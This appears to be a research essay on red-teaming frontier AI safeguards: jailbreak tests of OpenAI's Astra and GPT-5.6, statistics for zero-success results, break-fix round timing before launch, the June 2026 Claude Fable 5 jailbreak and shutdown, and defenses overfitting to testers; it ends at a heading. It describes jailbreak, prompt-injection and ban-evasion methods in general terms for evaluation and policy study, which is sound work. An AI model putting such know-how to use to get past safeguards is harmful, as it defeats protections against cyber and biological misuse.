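OpenAI's staff had access to the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies, so an outsider might have needed longer. OpenAI says one measured part of this search took about 200,000 A100-equivalent hours. That is less than the figure for GPT-5.6, but it excludes the attacking models' computing, so the two figures don't show which model OpenAI tested harder.

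Four private organizations also attacked Astra, through a testing interface that showed them which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. This is the best result from outside testers in the record so far, and other signs also suggest that Astra is harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6.

The change from many findings to none could, however, partly reflect a change in what OpenAI counted. For Astra, OpenAI first checked how much prohibited behavior a jailbreak unlocked, and then how much of the model's ability survived. A jailbreak that got a few prohibited answers but left the model too impaired to write an exploit might not have counted. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that it had mitigated "all findings," which may have included weaker ones.

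In this part of the Astra card, OpenAI describes jailbreak testing by its own staff and the four private organizations, and a check by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, of how the safeguards handled harmful and harmless biology requests. It doesn't mention a new attempt by UK AISI, which had broken GPT-5.6 in every round. UK AISI may have done work that OpenAI didn't publish, but without a published result, outsiders can't tell whether the most successful known attackers would still have got through.

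### Why old attacks flatter a new model

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the day Astra launched, cites its jailbreak testing as a reason for calling Astra significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. In one comparison, which used a fixed set of adversarial prompts about high-risk biology, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% and Astra refused 97.3%. The models were tested without the classifiers that normally surround them.

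OpenAI explains that attacking models had written these prompts specifically to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so the earlier models were bound to do badly. If a team tries 1,000 attacks on an old model and keeps only the 50 that work, the old model will score close to zero on those 50. A new model that is just as easy to jailbreak, but with 50 different attacks, will score close to 100%. Replaying old jailbreaks on a new model has the same bias.

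OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking model that it hadn't used to produce Astra's training data, so Astra couldn't have done well on them just by learning that attacker's habits. OpenAI also tested Astra against attackers that adjusted their approach during the conversation, and Astra did better than earlier models there too. The improvement is probably real, but the gap between 5.8% and 97.3% exaggerates it.

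### Later models

In late September OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, with the same set of safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts. In OpenAI's tests of how well the models themselves resist jailbreaks, both did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI describes no new attack by outside testers on the complete systems.

UK AISI expected to find more jailbreaks in these safeguards, which now protect different models. That is a reason to test them again, though a developer might reasonably think that familiar safeguards need less testing. At least one layer of GPT-6 Sol's protection, the activation classifiers, must also be new. The better refusals may make up for any weakness, which a new attack would test.

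Outside testers can attack a fix again only if the developer gives them access. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports on a launch where UK AISI didn't get access.

### What zero successes can show

A result of 0% means more if it comes from many tries. Suppose that each try of an attack succeeds with probability *p*, and that the tries are independent, so that one result doesn't affect the next. The chance that all *n* tries fail is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably consistent with *n* failures, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

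*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If an attack fails in all 300 tries, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 1%. The true rate may well be zero, but the test can't rule out that the attack works once in every hundred tries. The bound applies only to that attack on the version tested.

An attacker can keep repeating an attack that works only 1% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The next table shows how many times in a row an attack must fail in testing before a developer can be confident that a persistent attacker will fail.

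| Tries without a success | 95% upper bound per try | Chance of a success in 100 tries, at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | more than 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 5,840 | 0.05% | 5% |

To be 95% confident that an attacker has at most a 5% chance of success, the developer needs to try the attack about 58 times as often as the attacker will, and every try must fail. Automated tests can run that many tries fairly easily, but a human tester replaying a long agentic attack by hand can't.

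Some of OpenAI's tests for Astra take retries into account. In its tests with adaptive attackers, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts. The security company Gray Swan also allowed repeated attempts when it tested prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to hijack an AI agent through third-party text, such as a web page. OpenAI reports that with 15 attempts at each scenario, Gray Swan's attacks succeeded against Astra an estimated 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to work in every scenario, a test that allowed only one attempt would have put Astra's rate at about 0.6%.

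### When the tries are not independent

Real tries are rarely independent, and this can make the simple calculation wrong in either direction.

A classifier will usually give identical text an identical score. If it blocks a prompt once, it will probably block it 300 times, so replaying it 300 times tests the classifier little more than replaying it once. An attacker who keeps sending that prompt will also keep failing, and in that case the 63% figure is much too high. But if the attacker changes a few words, the 300 replays are very weak evidence of what will happen.

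Averages can also hide differences between tasks. OpenAI's automated attack solved 10.0% of the CyberGym tasks. It might have had a one-in-ten chance on every task, in which case an attacker who tried any one task 20 times would have an 88% chance of solving it. Or it might have worked every time on a tenth of the tasks and never on the rest, in which case retrying would not help. Distinguishing between these cases requires trying each task repeatedly.

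Human attackers learn as they go. A tester who sees that a request failed at the last layer will try something different next time, so the hundredth try may be much more likely to work than the first. The calculation for independent tries therefore underestimates the tester's chance of success.

In one test, OpenAI used malicious emails to attack its dots, which are always-on AI agents that run on Astra and can read a user's email. In each of 100 separate chains, an attacking model wrote an email and revised it based on the agent's response. The size of the test therefore depends on whether one counts the 100 chains or the 2,638 valid attempts within them. According to OpenAI, none of those attempts succeeded.

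If the 2,638 failed attempts were independent, the upper bound on the chance that a single email would succeed would be about 0.11%. But the attempts in a chain were revisions of one another, so they may have shared the same flaw. It is more cautious to count each chain as one try. With 100 chains without a success, the upper bound is about 3% for the chance that an attacker who keeps revising an email would succeed at some point in a new chain.

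None of the 2,638 automated attempts to attack the dots succeeded, but human testers found weaknesses in how the dots handled sensitive information and when the dots asked for permission. OpenAI changed the rules for asking permission, which solved the problem in the scenarios it selected for retesting. It launched the dots while still working on known vulnerabilities, which it judged hard to exploit.

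### How account bans change the calculation

An attacker can make 100 tries only if the developer lets them. Suppose that OpenAI closes an account after ten failed attempts, and that each try has a 1% chance of success. An attacker with one account has a 9.6% chance of getting through (1 − 0.99¹⁰). With ten accounts, the attacker gets 100 tries and the chance is 63% again. More generally, if each account allows *a* tries and the attacker has *m* accounts, the chance of at least one success is

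1 − (1 − *p*)^(*am*)

Bans therefore help most when new accounts are expensive or hard to get. OpenAI listed multiple accounts, account takeovers and banned users who return among the ways an attacker might get around ChatGPT Agent's biological safeguards. Enforcement is also less automatic than in this example, since OpenAI bans users only in more serious cases.

Bans are better at stopping people who are developing a jailbreak than people who already have one, so they can't replace a fix. OpenAI expected that someone trying to make a biological weapon would have to keep probing the model for weeks or months, giving its staff many chances to notice. But someone who copies a finished jailbreak that works nine times out of ten needs very few tries, and if the monitors miss the successful ones, there may be almost nothing to trigger a ban.

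When testers work with bans switched off, as UK AISI did, their success rate doesn't reflect the protection that bans add. The developer can correct for this with a count of the flags before the first success. If the system flagged 40 attempts, and the developer would normally close an account after ten flags, an outsider making the same attempts would lose four accounts and succeed on the fifth.

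## How many rounds fit before launch

Every attack, fix and retest before launch has to fit between the day testers get a model and the day the public does. For GPT-5.6 that period was 36 days, from June 3, 2026, when OpenAI gave four private teams access, to July 9, when it released the model. UK AISI often developed jailbreaks within hours, but each round also has to leave time for a fix and a retest.

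### Where the time in a round goes

A round consists of the attack, the developer's reproduction of it, the fix, regression checks, and delivery of a new version to the testers. The time per round, *T*, is the sum of the durations of these stages.

Developers publish very little about how long each stage takes. The times in the second column below are assumptions, chosen to add up to a week.

| Stage | Assumed time | Evidence on real times |
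|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1 day | Six hours for GPT-5.5; about two days to extend a Claude Fable 5 jailbreak to agentic work |
| Reproduction | 1 day | OpenAI gives no times |
| Fix | 2 days | One business day for ChatGPT Agent's software flaws; 16 to 24 hours for Sangfor's automated classifier updates |
| Regression checks | 2 days | OpenAI gives no times |
| Delivery | 1 day | OpenAI gives no times, but a delivery went wrong for GPT-5.5 |

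Reproducing a jailbreak can take a while because OpenAI's longer cyber benchmarks can require the model to use software tools over hundreds of steps. OpenAI reduced this work for GPT-6 Astra by screening jailbreaks on a small part of ExploitBench before running all of it. It also asked testers to submit a record of the whole attack so its staff didn't have to reconstruct the steps.

### From days to rounds

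At some point before launch, the developer has to stop changing the safeguards and check the launch configuration. No new round can begin during this final freeze. If testers have access for *W* days and the freeze lasts *F* days, then

rounds = ⌊(*W* − *F*) / *T*⌋

The brackets mean that the result is rounded down, since a round that ends halfway leaves a fix that nobody has finished or delivered.

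For GPT-5.6, *W* is 36. OpenAI doesn't publish the other two values, so assume a freeze of seven days and a round of seven days. That leaves 29 days for testing, and 29/7 is about 4.1, so four rounds fit. The number changes quickly with the length of a round:

| Assumed days per round | Rounds in 36 days, with a 7-day freeze |
|---|---|
| 3 | 9 |
| 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 4 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 14 | 2 |
| 21 | 1 |

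Four one-week rounds take 28 of the 29 available days. If rounds overrun by more than six hours on average, only three fit. Shortening each round to six days doesn't make room for a fifth, because five would take 30 days, but shortening each to five days does. Giving up the freeze entirely would also add only one round, and the developer would then launch a configuration that nobody had checked.

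Four rounds may produce only three retested fixes. Testers attack each fix at the start of the next round, so the fourth is retested only if there is time for one more attack before the freeze. In this example, the spare day is just enough. If that last attack succeeds, the developer has to break the freeze, delay the launch or release a model with a known bypass.

### Launch calendars in 2026

The published record is too thin to check the formula against most real launches.

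| Launch | Outside testers' time before release | Rounds documented |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April 23) | Not published | One successful attack by UK AISI, several updates, and a retest that couldn't verify them |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 9) | UK AISI called its window "compressed" | Attacks on an earlier version and on the final one |
| GPT-5.6 (July 9) | 36 days for four private teams; UK AISI's dates not published | "Several" with UK AISI, exact number not published |
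| GPT-6 Astra (September 3) | Not published | Number not published |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna (September 22) | No new outside attack on the complete systems described | None |

Across the industry, outside reviewers' access before release has ranged from none to more than 20 business days, with some reviewers getting less than a week. Assuming the same freeze and round length, less than a week is too short for a complete round, and 20 business days allows three.

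Testing can also continue until shortly before launch. On September 1, two days before Astra's release, OpenAI wrote that it was running a new wave of attacks with its latest automated attackers. A jailbreak found then might get a quick fix, but the fix would get very little testing before the release.

The work described in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) took much longer and was spread over two launches. UK AISI submitted a dozen or more reports over roughly three months, or about one a week. This rate only partly supports the assumed seven-day round, because OpenAI may have fixed several reports together or needed several attempts to fix one.

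### Whether attacks or fixes take longer

UK AISI took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. Suppose a round lasted seven days, with everything else taking the remaining 6.75 days. Even if the testers could find the jailbreak instantly, only four rounds would fit in the 29 available days. If the developer halved the time for everything else, eight would fit.

OpenAI gave UK AISI a misconfigured version of GPT-5.5 to retest. A mistake like this can waste a whole round, because the testers can't learn anything about the fix until they get another version. A short automated check that the test version matches the intended configuration would take much less time than repeating the round.

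The GPT-5.6 record supports the same conclusion. If UK AISI often needed only hours to develop a jailbreak, it had time to find jailbreaks for far more than "several" rounds in a few weeks. Making and delivering fixes probably took up most of the time, though the institute also evaluated GPT-5.6's alignment and how well others could monitor the model's reasoning. The dates of individual reports and fixes would settle the matter, but OpenAI doesn't publish them.

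For launches like these two, faster fixing and delivery would probably gain more rounds than faster attacks, but this could change as safeguards improve. The four private teams that attacked Astra found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, so there were no such jailbreaks from them to fix. If a successful attack takes two weeks and the other stages still take 6.75 days, only one round fits in 29 days. Instant fixes would raise that only to two. Testers would then need longer access most, since a team that has a model for three days can't tell whether it would have succeeded in ten.

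Developers can start on the next finding before the current round finishes. OpenAI improved GPT-5.6's safeguards while the private teams were still attacking them. If the first fix takes seven days, and testers supply enough new findings for staff to complete another fix every two days after that, the developer could make 12 fixes in 29 days. But the testers would have found many of those bypasses on versions without the latest fixes, so the developer would fix more bypasses while learning less about how well each fix holds up. Adding more teams would produce more findings, but the same staff would have to fix them all.

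### What another round is worth

There is little evidence about how much safer each round makes a model. In 2024, Microsoft trained its small Phi-3 language models through repeated rounds in what it called a "break-fix" cycle. Its staff attacked the models, identified weaknesses, added training data and tested again, and the models improved on safety benchmarks. However, that work was mainly about training a model to behave safely, and it did not test a modern safeguard stack against attacks by a government institute.

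OpenAI reports that outside testing of GPT-5.5 helped confirm that later configurations better resisted jailbreak strategies seen earlier, but it gives no figures for each configuration. The drop from 10.0% to 0% for GPT-5.6 is a measured improvement, but only on one of OpenAI's own attacks.

A better measure would be the time that equally skilled testers need to find a new universal jailbreak in each round. Suppose they need six hours at first and each fix doubles that. After four fixes they would need 96 hours, or 12 eight-hour days. If each fix blocks only the reported jailbreak, they would still need about six hours after the fourth, and the developer's month of work would have added almost no protection against new attacks.

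Developers already have most of the data for this comparison. They would also need to record how long the testers worked, including rounds in which they found nothing, and what inside information they had. Otherwise, a good fix could look useless because the testers got faster as they learned the system.

### Ways to gain time

The simplest way to fit in more rounds is to keep testing between launches. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 came out 77 days apart, which would allow ten rounds instead of four under the same assumptions. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that ongoing collaborations "can go deeper and yield more value than one-off pre-deployment evaluations."

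With continuous access, some of the rounds between launches would test the old model, and testers can't fully check the new model's activation classifiers in advance. Continuous access also gives more people more time to learn how the safeguards work, and it can create more opportunities for tampering or theft unless the developer secures it carefully.

More staff can shorten the stages that people do by hand, but they don't necessarily make a classifier train faster. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved employees from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards.

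A developer can also release a model to a small group first. OpenAI initially gave a group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities and planned to expand access later through Daybreak Blue, its program for defensive security work. This limits how many people can misuse a bypass while testing continues. The main drawback is that other defenders have to wait. Trusted users are also unlikely to behave like determined attackers, although someone could steal one of their accounts.

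A developer may also learn little from a limited preview about the safeguards everyone else will get. In OpenAI's tests of useful defensive work, Astra with its standard safeguards completed 2.4% of tasks that involved creating a proof-of-concept exploit, compared with 92% with Daybreak Blue. Months of safe use by Daybreak Blue members wouldn't show that outsiders can't jailbreak the stricter public version, so someone still has to test that version by attacking it.

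Delaying the release gives everyone more time, provided that testers keep their access. Under the earlier assumptions, three extra weeks would have allowed seven rounds for GPT-5.6 instead of four. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks, but it used the time to strengthen and test protections against both misuse and the model's own unauthorized actions. A delay costs the company revenue and keeps a useful model from its customers, including people who would use it to fix software. A competitor may also release a similar model in the meantime.

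Testing after launch has no deadline, and testers can attack the same configuration that the public uses. OpenAI planned to run automated attacks on GPT-5.6 continuously after its release and to do more testing with UK AISI. For Astra, OpenAI runs a response program around the clock. Anthropic is creating a team to monitor its main jailbreak-reporting channels at all hours, and plans to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class.

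The drawback of testing after launch is that the public is exposed during each round. If the attack takes six hours and the rest of the round takes 6.75 days, the bypass stays open for nearly a week after its discovery. Testing after launch is therefore a reasonable addition to testing before launch, but a poor substitute for it when a single successful use of a bypass could do great damage.

### Rules on testing time and release

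The US executive order of June 2, 2026, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for early government access to the most cyber-capable models. Under the framework, developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners. The public release might come later still, which could leave more time for testing.

BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. With a seven-day freeze and seven-day rounds, 14 days would allow one round, 30 days three and 90 days eleven. But the order sets 30 days as a maximum, so a developer could take part and provide much less time. The order also calls for classified tests of models' cyber capabilities but not of their safeguards, so the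 government could spend the entire period on capabilities.

Anthropic has pledged to give designated US government partners early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, with staff available to help during testing. It hasn't promised a particular number of days.

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how companies that sign it should handle severe risks, including what time and resources they should give evaluators. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for these risks. A company can skip this assessment if its model is already proven comparably safe, or if it can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. Evaluators should get adequate access to the model,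 which can include versions with the fewest safety measures.

An assessment can take place without any fix or second attack, so the duty to carry one out doesn't require a passed retest before release. The code does require companies to judge the remaining risk acceptable before they release a model, but they make that judgment themselves. The US order rules out mandatory approval and doesn't require a passed retest either.

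OpenAI's rules didn't require an outside retest for GPT-5.5. Its internal Safety Advisory Group found that the cyber safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk, and the company launched the model. An outside test played a larger part in June 2026, when Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 and CAISI tested it while the model was offline for more than two weeks. But Anthropic had already released the model by then.

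## The Claude Fable 5 case of June 2026

In June 2026, a jailbreak report led to Claude Fable 5 going offline for almost three weeks. This is the only public case of its kind, and Anthropic and the US government have never publicly agreed on how serious the jailbreak was.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small number of Project Glasswing partners could use it. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had notified the government of the launch several times and that officials hadn't objected.

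That week, researchers at Amazon found a way to get cybersecurity help from Fable 5 that its safeguards should have blocked. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to its models. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also brought up the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Fable 5 had been public for only two days, which left Anthropic very little time to triage the report.

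Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model, so Amazon may not have gone around Anthropic on its own initiative.

The government called Anthropic at 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to Axios' source. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export control order from the Commerce Department that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. They were offline by about 10 p.m.

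Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited set of US users. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these users were more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

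Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, came back before Fable 5. This makes sense because the government could approve the organizations that used Mythos 5, while Fable 5 had to be safe no matter who signed up.

### How serious the bypass was

The government's public case was short. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that a highly credible partner, trusted by both Anthropic and the government, had found a jailbreak. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that officials had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt they had "proof." According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, the workaround gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. That would be very serious, but officials published no test results to support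 the claim.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the finding a narrow, non-universal jailbreak that had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It said that other public models could find them without any bypass.

In its fuller account of June 30, Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 had also, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The company had tried to reproduce the findings with less capable models. Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8 all found the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos.

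The exploit demonstration may have mattered more to Amazon than the list of vulnerabilities. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* cites people familiar with Amazon's concerns, who said the concerns centered on Fable 5's ability to write "proofs of concept," which show that a flaw is exploitable. Security teams use these to understand flaws, but attackers can build on them. Anthropic also separates the two kinds of output in its July list of cyber uses. It classifies fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities as benign, and developing exploits as high-risk work that Fable 5's classifiers should block.

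Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and coauthored the international standards for vulnerability disclosure, read the Amazon paper at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but would help repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the patches. Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work and "not a guardrail bypass."

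However, a model has to find a flaw before fixing it. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that an attacker could use the same process to find vulnerabilities. Moussouris answers that defenders gain more from this ability than attackers do, and that capable models need to have it.

Moussouris was well qualified to judge the paper, but Anthropic had chosen her. She told The Atlantic that the company wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison 2026). The administration still distrusted her, and Kahn cites an Axios report that officials saw her as a "radical Democrat." Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order, arguing partly that other models could do the same things. They were well placed to judge other models, but Moussouris, who also signed, believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper.

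Anthropic's comparison shows that weaker models could match the results in Amazon's report, but it leaves open whether the technique could produce results they couldn't match. Code with known or planted flaws is convenient for testing because researchers can check the model's answers, but if the flaws are easy to find, weak and strong models will both find them. Someone could have tried the technique on code with flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't, but neither side's public account includes such a test.

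The accounts also differ on how many findings there were. Anthropic understood that the government had received one potential jailbreak. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called officials, and Fox Business reports that five other companies had found a workaround. Moussouris and Anthropic were assessing the wrong evidence if the other companies had found something worse than Amazon did. If all the companies had found the same thing, the case mainly shows that it was easy to find.

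Nolan also mentions a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House hadn't raised Chinese access with it. Logs might help show whether the group had used the jailbreak. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, and the model had been out for only three days, so the company could have searched for the technique across the whole period. Anthropic doesn't mention a search in its June 30 account.

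The two sides had no agreed scale for judging the severity of the bypass. On Anthropic's later CJS scale, it would be rated zero if weaker models could do everything it allowed. The administration was apparently judging the bypass partly by how capable the underlying model was. One official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they hadn't reached the level of Mythos. By that reasoning, a small flaw in Fable 5's safeguards could be alarming even if nobody had yet used it to get anything dangerous.

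### Whether Anthropic refused to act

According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls after he refused. In Politico's more detailed account, officials urged Anthropic to take the model down voluntarily and work with them on the vulnerabilities. Amodei asked for more time and information but didn't commit to withdrawing the model, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision."

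A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had received no details in the first call and had never refused to fix anything. The two sides also disagree about whether Amodei was reachable. An official said the company had claimed he was at a wellness retreat, while the source said there was no retreat and executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

Much of this can be reconciled if the choice to fix or withdraw came with a 90-minute deadline. Even Sangfor's automated system takes at least 16 hours to update a small classifier, so Anthropic couldn't have retrained and checked one in that time. Anthropic could have refused to withdraw the model while still being willing to fix it, and an official who wanted the model offline that afternoon could have described that as a refusal.

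The accounts of the timing are harder to reconcile. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. Anthropic's source describes the 1 p.m. call and its 90-minute deadline, and the company says it had no earlier warning of a national security threat.

Anthropic could perhaps have offered a temporary measure, such as a lower classifier threshold, while it investigated, though officials might have rejected it. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated. Anthropic thought the finding was minor, so it had little reason to respond urgently.

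### The new classifier

*How the world's top AI models were revived* (Axios, 2026) cites a US official who said Anthropic wanted to prove it had already resolved everything and was only fine-tuning further changes. CAISI and the NSA judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate, and the company made more. If this account is right, the safeguards went through at least two rounds of changes while the model was offline.

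The result was a new classifier aimed at the behavior in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the company says, the model may provide information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

The 99% figure measures how the safeguards respond to the reported technique. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts were made or who made them, and it gives no separate figure for variants. Variants matter a lot because the technique resembled normal programming work, and programmers can ask for the same repair in many ways.

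Moussouris had warned that the behavior "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying would only make the model less useful for defense. She was partly right. Anthropic blocked the reported technique, but the fix caused more false positives in routine coding. Anthropic doesn't say how many more.

Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answers the blocked requests. Anthropic says it could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit demonstration, so someone who tried Amazon's technique after July 1 might get much the same help, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards blocked the request. The fix may therefore have removed very little of any danger posed by the answers Amazon had obtained. It makes more sense as a precaution, in case the technique could also get something from Fable 5 that Opus 4.8 can't provide.

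Anthropic probably would not have given this finding such priority on severity alone, since it considered the behavior a borderline case within its safety margin. But its best model was offline, and it needed the government's approval to restore it. Its response therefore depended less on how dangerous the bypass was than on what CAISI, the NSA and several agency heads would accept.

### CAISI's retest

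Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong." Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* presents "extraordinarily strong" as CAISI's own description, but its source is Anthropic. Neither CAISI nor its parent agency, NIST, appears to have published its own statement about the test.

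The Commerce Department didn't provide the missing details either. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* quotes a post in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5." The post confirms the approval but doesn't explain what CAISI tested or found. The US official who spoke to Axios confirmed that CAISI helped judge the changes, but the article gives no methods or figures.

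The public record does not show whether CAISI ran a replay test, a fresh attack test or both. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards, which suggests a comparison, perhaps with the same attacks on each.

Anthropic described its work with CAISI and UK AISI in 2025 in much more detail, including an automated system the testers had used to refine a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. It could have given a similar account of the 2026 retest without revealing a working attack.

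Anthropic's sentence is also hard to reconcile with the official's account. It seems odd that CAISI rejected Anthropic's first changes to the safeguards if it thought even the old ones were extraordinarily strong. CAISI may have thought the safeguards were strong overall but that this gap still needed closing. Or Anthropic may have summarized a more qualified judgment generously.

Even so, this retest was binding in a way that the retests before other launches were not. Fable 5 stayed offline until the government was satisfied, and the government's testers had already shown that they were willing to reject a fix. OpenAI, by contrast, released GPT-5.5 although UK AISI had been unable to verify its final safeguards.

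Amazon also approved of the improved protections. Amy Herzog, the security chief of its cloud division, writes in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that Amazon's AI red team worked on them with Anthropic and believes that they further reduce the risk of misuse. Amazon's opinion is useful because its researchers found the original bypass and know the technique better than anyone. But Herzog doesn't say whether the team attacked the final version, and Amazon had a commercial interest because it was about to resume selling access to Fable 5.

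### Anthropic's commitments to the government

When the controls were lifted, Anthropic promised to give the US government early access to its most capable models, notice of significant jailbreaks and a chance to test the safeguards the company builds in response. It also promised to share its threat intelligence reports with the government before publishing them, to provide computing power and dedicated staff for joint research, and to help develop a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

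In these commitments, Anthropic promises to report "significant" jailbreaks to the government, so officials should hear about the next serious one from the company. The commitments might not have covered Amazon's finding, because Anthropic considered it minor. Unless the two sides agree on what counts as significant, officials could still learn about a jailbreak from someone else even if Anthropic keeps its promise.

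Little public evidence shows whether Anthropic has kept these commitments. It has delivered the HackerOne program and a draft of the severity scale, two related things it announced on June 30. Its July post about them mentions feedback from the government, but no jailbreaks reported to officials or new safeguards shared with them. Anthropic may still have kept its commitments, since the post came soon after the announcement and such exchanges would normally be confidential. The commitments concern the US government, so UK AISI's lack of early access to a later Claude model wouldn't break them.

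Anthropic could make the commitments easier to check, without giving attackers anything useful, by publishing how many jailbreaks it has reported to the government, how soon after confirming them it did so, and how many of the resulting fixes CAISI has tried to bypass.

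## Whether defenses overfit to the team that tested them

Amazon's endorsement of Fable 5's improved protections is some evidence that the technique its researchers had reported no longer works. It is weaker evidence that the protections would hold against a team that works differently. The same problem arises whenever a developer fixes what one team reports and then asks that team to check the fix.

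A machine learning model overfits when it learns the peculiarities of its training examples instead of the general pattern, so it does well on those examples and badly on new ones. A defense overfits to the team that tested it when it stops that team's attacks but not comparable attacks by others.

Suppose teams A and B both attack a model, and the developer bases its fix only on A's reports. The invented figures below show how often each team gets a prohibited answer.

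| | Before the fix | After a fix that generalizes | After a fix that overfits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 40% | 2% | 2% |
| Team B | 35% | 3% | 30% |

If the developer invites only A back, it sees A's success rate drop from 40% to 2% with either fix. To tell the two fixes apart, it needs B's results from both before and after the fix. If B attacks for the first time afterward and succeeds in 30% of its attempts, the fix may have overfitted to A. But B may be a much stronger team that would have succeeded 80% of the time against the old version, in which case the fix helped a lot.

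### Prompts, habits and test lists

Overfitting to particular prompts is the easiest kind to detect. If a team reports one jailbreak in 20 similar wordings, a classifier trained on those prompts may learn to recognize a phrase they all share, and miss the same request when it is worded without that phrase. The developer's own staff can detect this by rewording the prompts.

A defense can also fit a team's habits. Every team has favorite approaches, languages and tools, so a year of its reports will contain many attacks of the kinds it likes and few of any other kind. Rewording those attacks won't reveal how the defense handles other kinds, because the reworded versions reflect the same habits, so someone outside the team has to test it.

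But even a new team may miss the problem if the defense has been overfitted to the developer's list of test requests. Anthropic's bounty testers try to get answers to eight target questions, OpenAI's biology bounty uses five, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-5.5 on malicious requests that OpenAI had supplied. If the safeguards protect the listed requests better than equally dangerous ones, every team that uses the list will get overly favorable results. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) reports that protection was uneven even within one category of misuse, with systems answering some malicious requests without any jailbreak. To find such gaps, testers have to write their own requests or use a list that the developer hasn't seen.

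### Twelve defenses that looked strong

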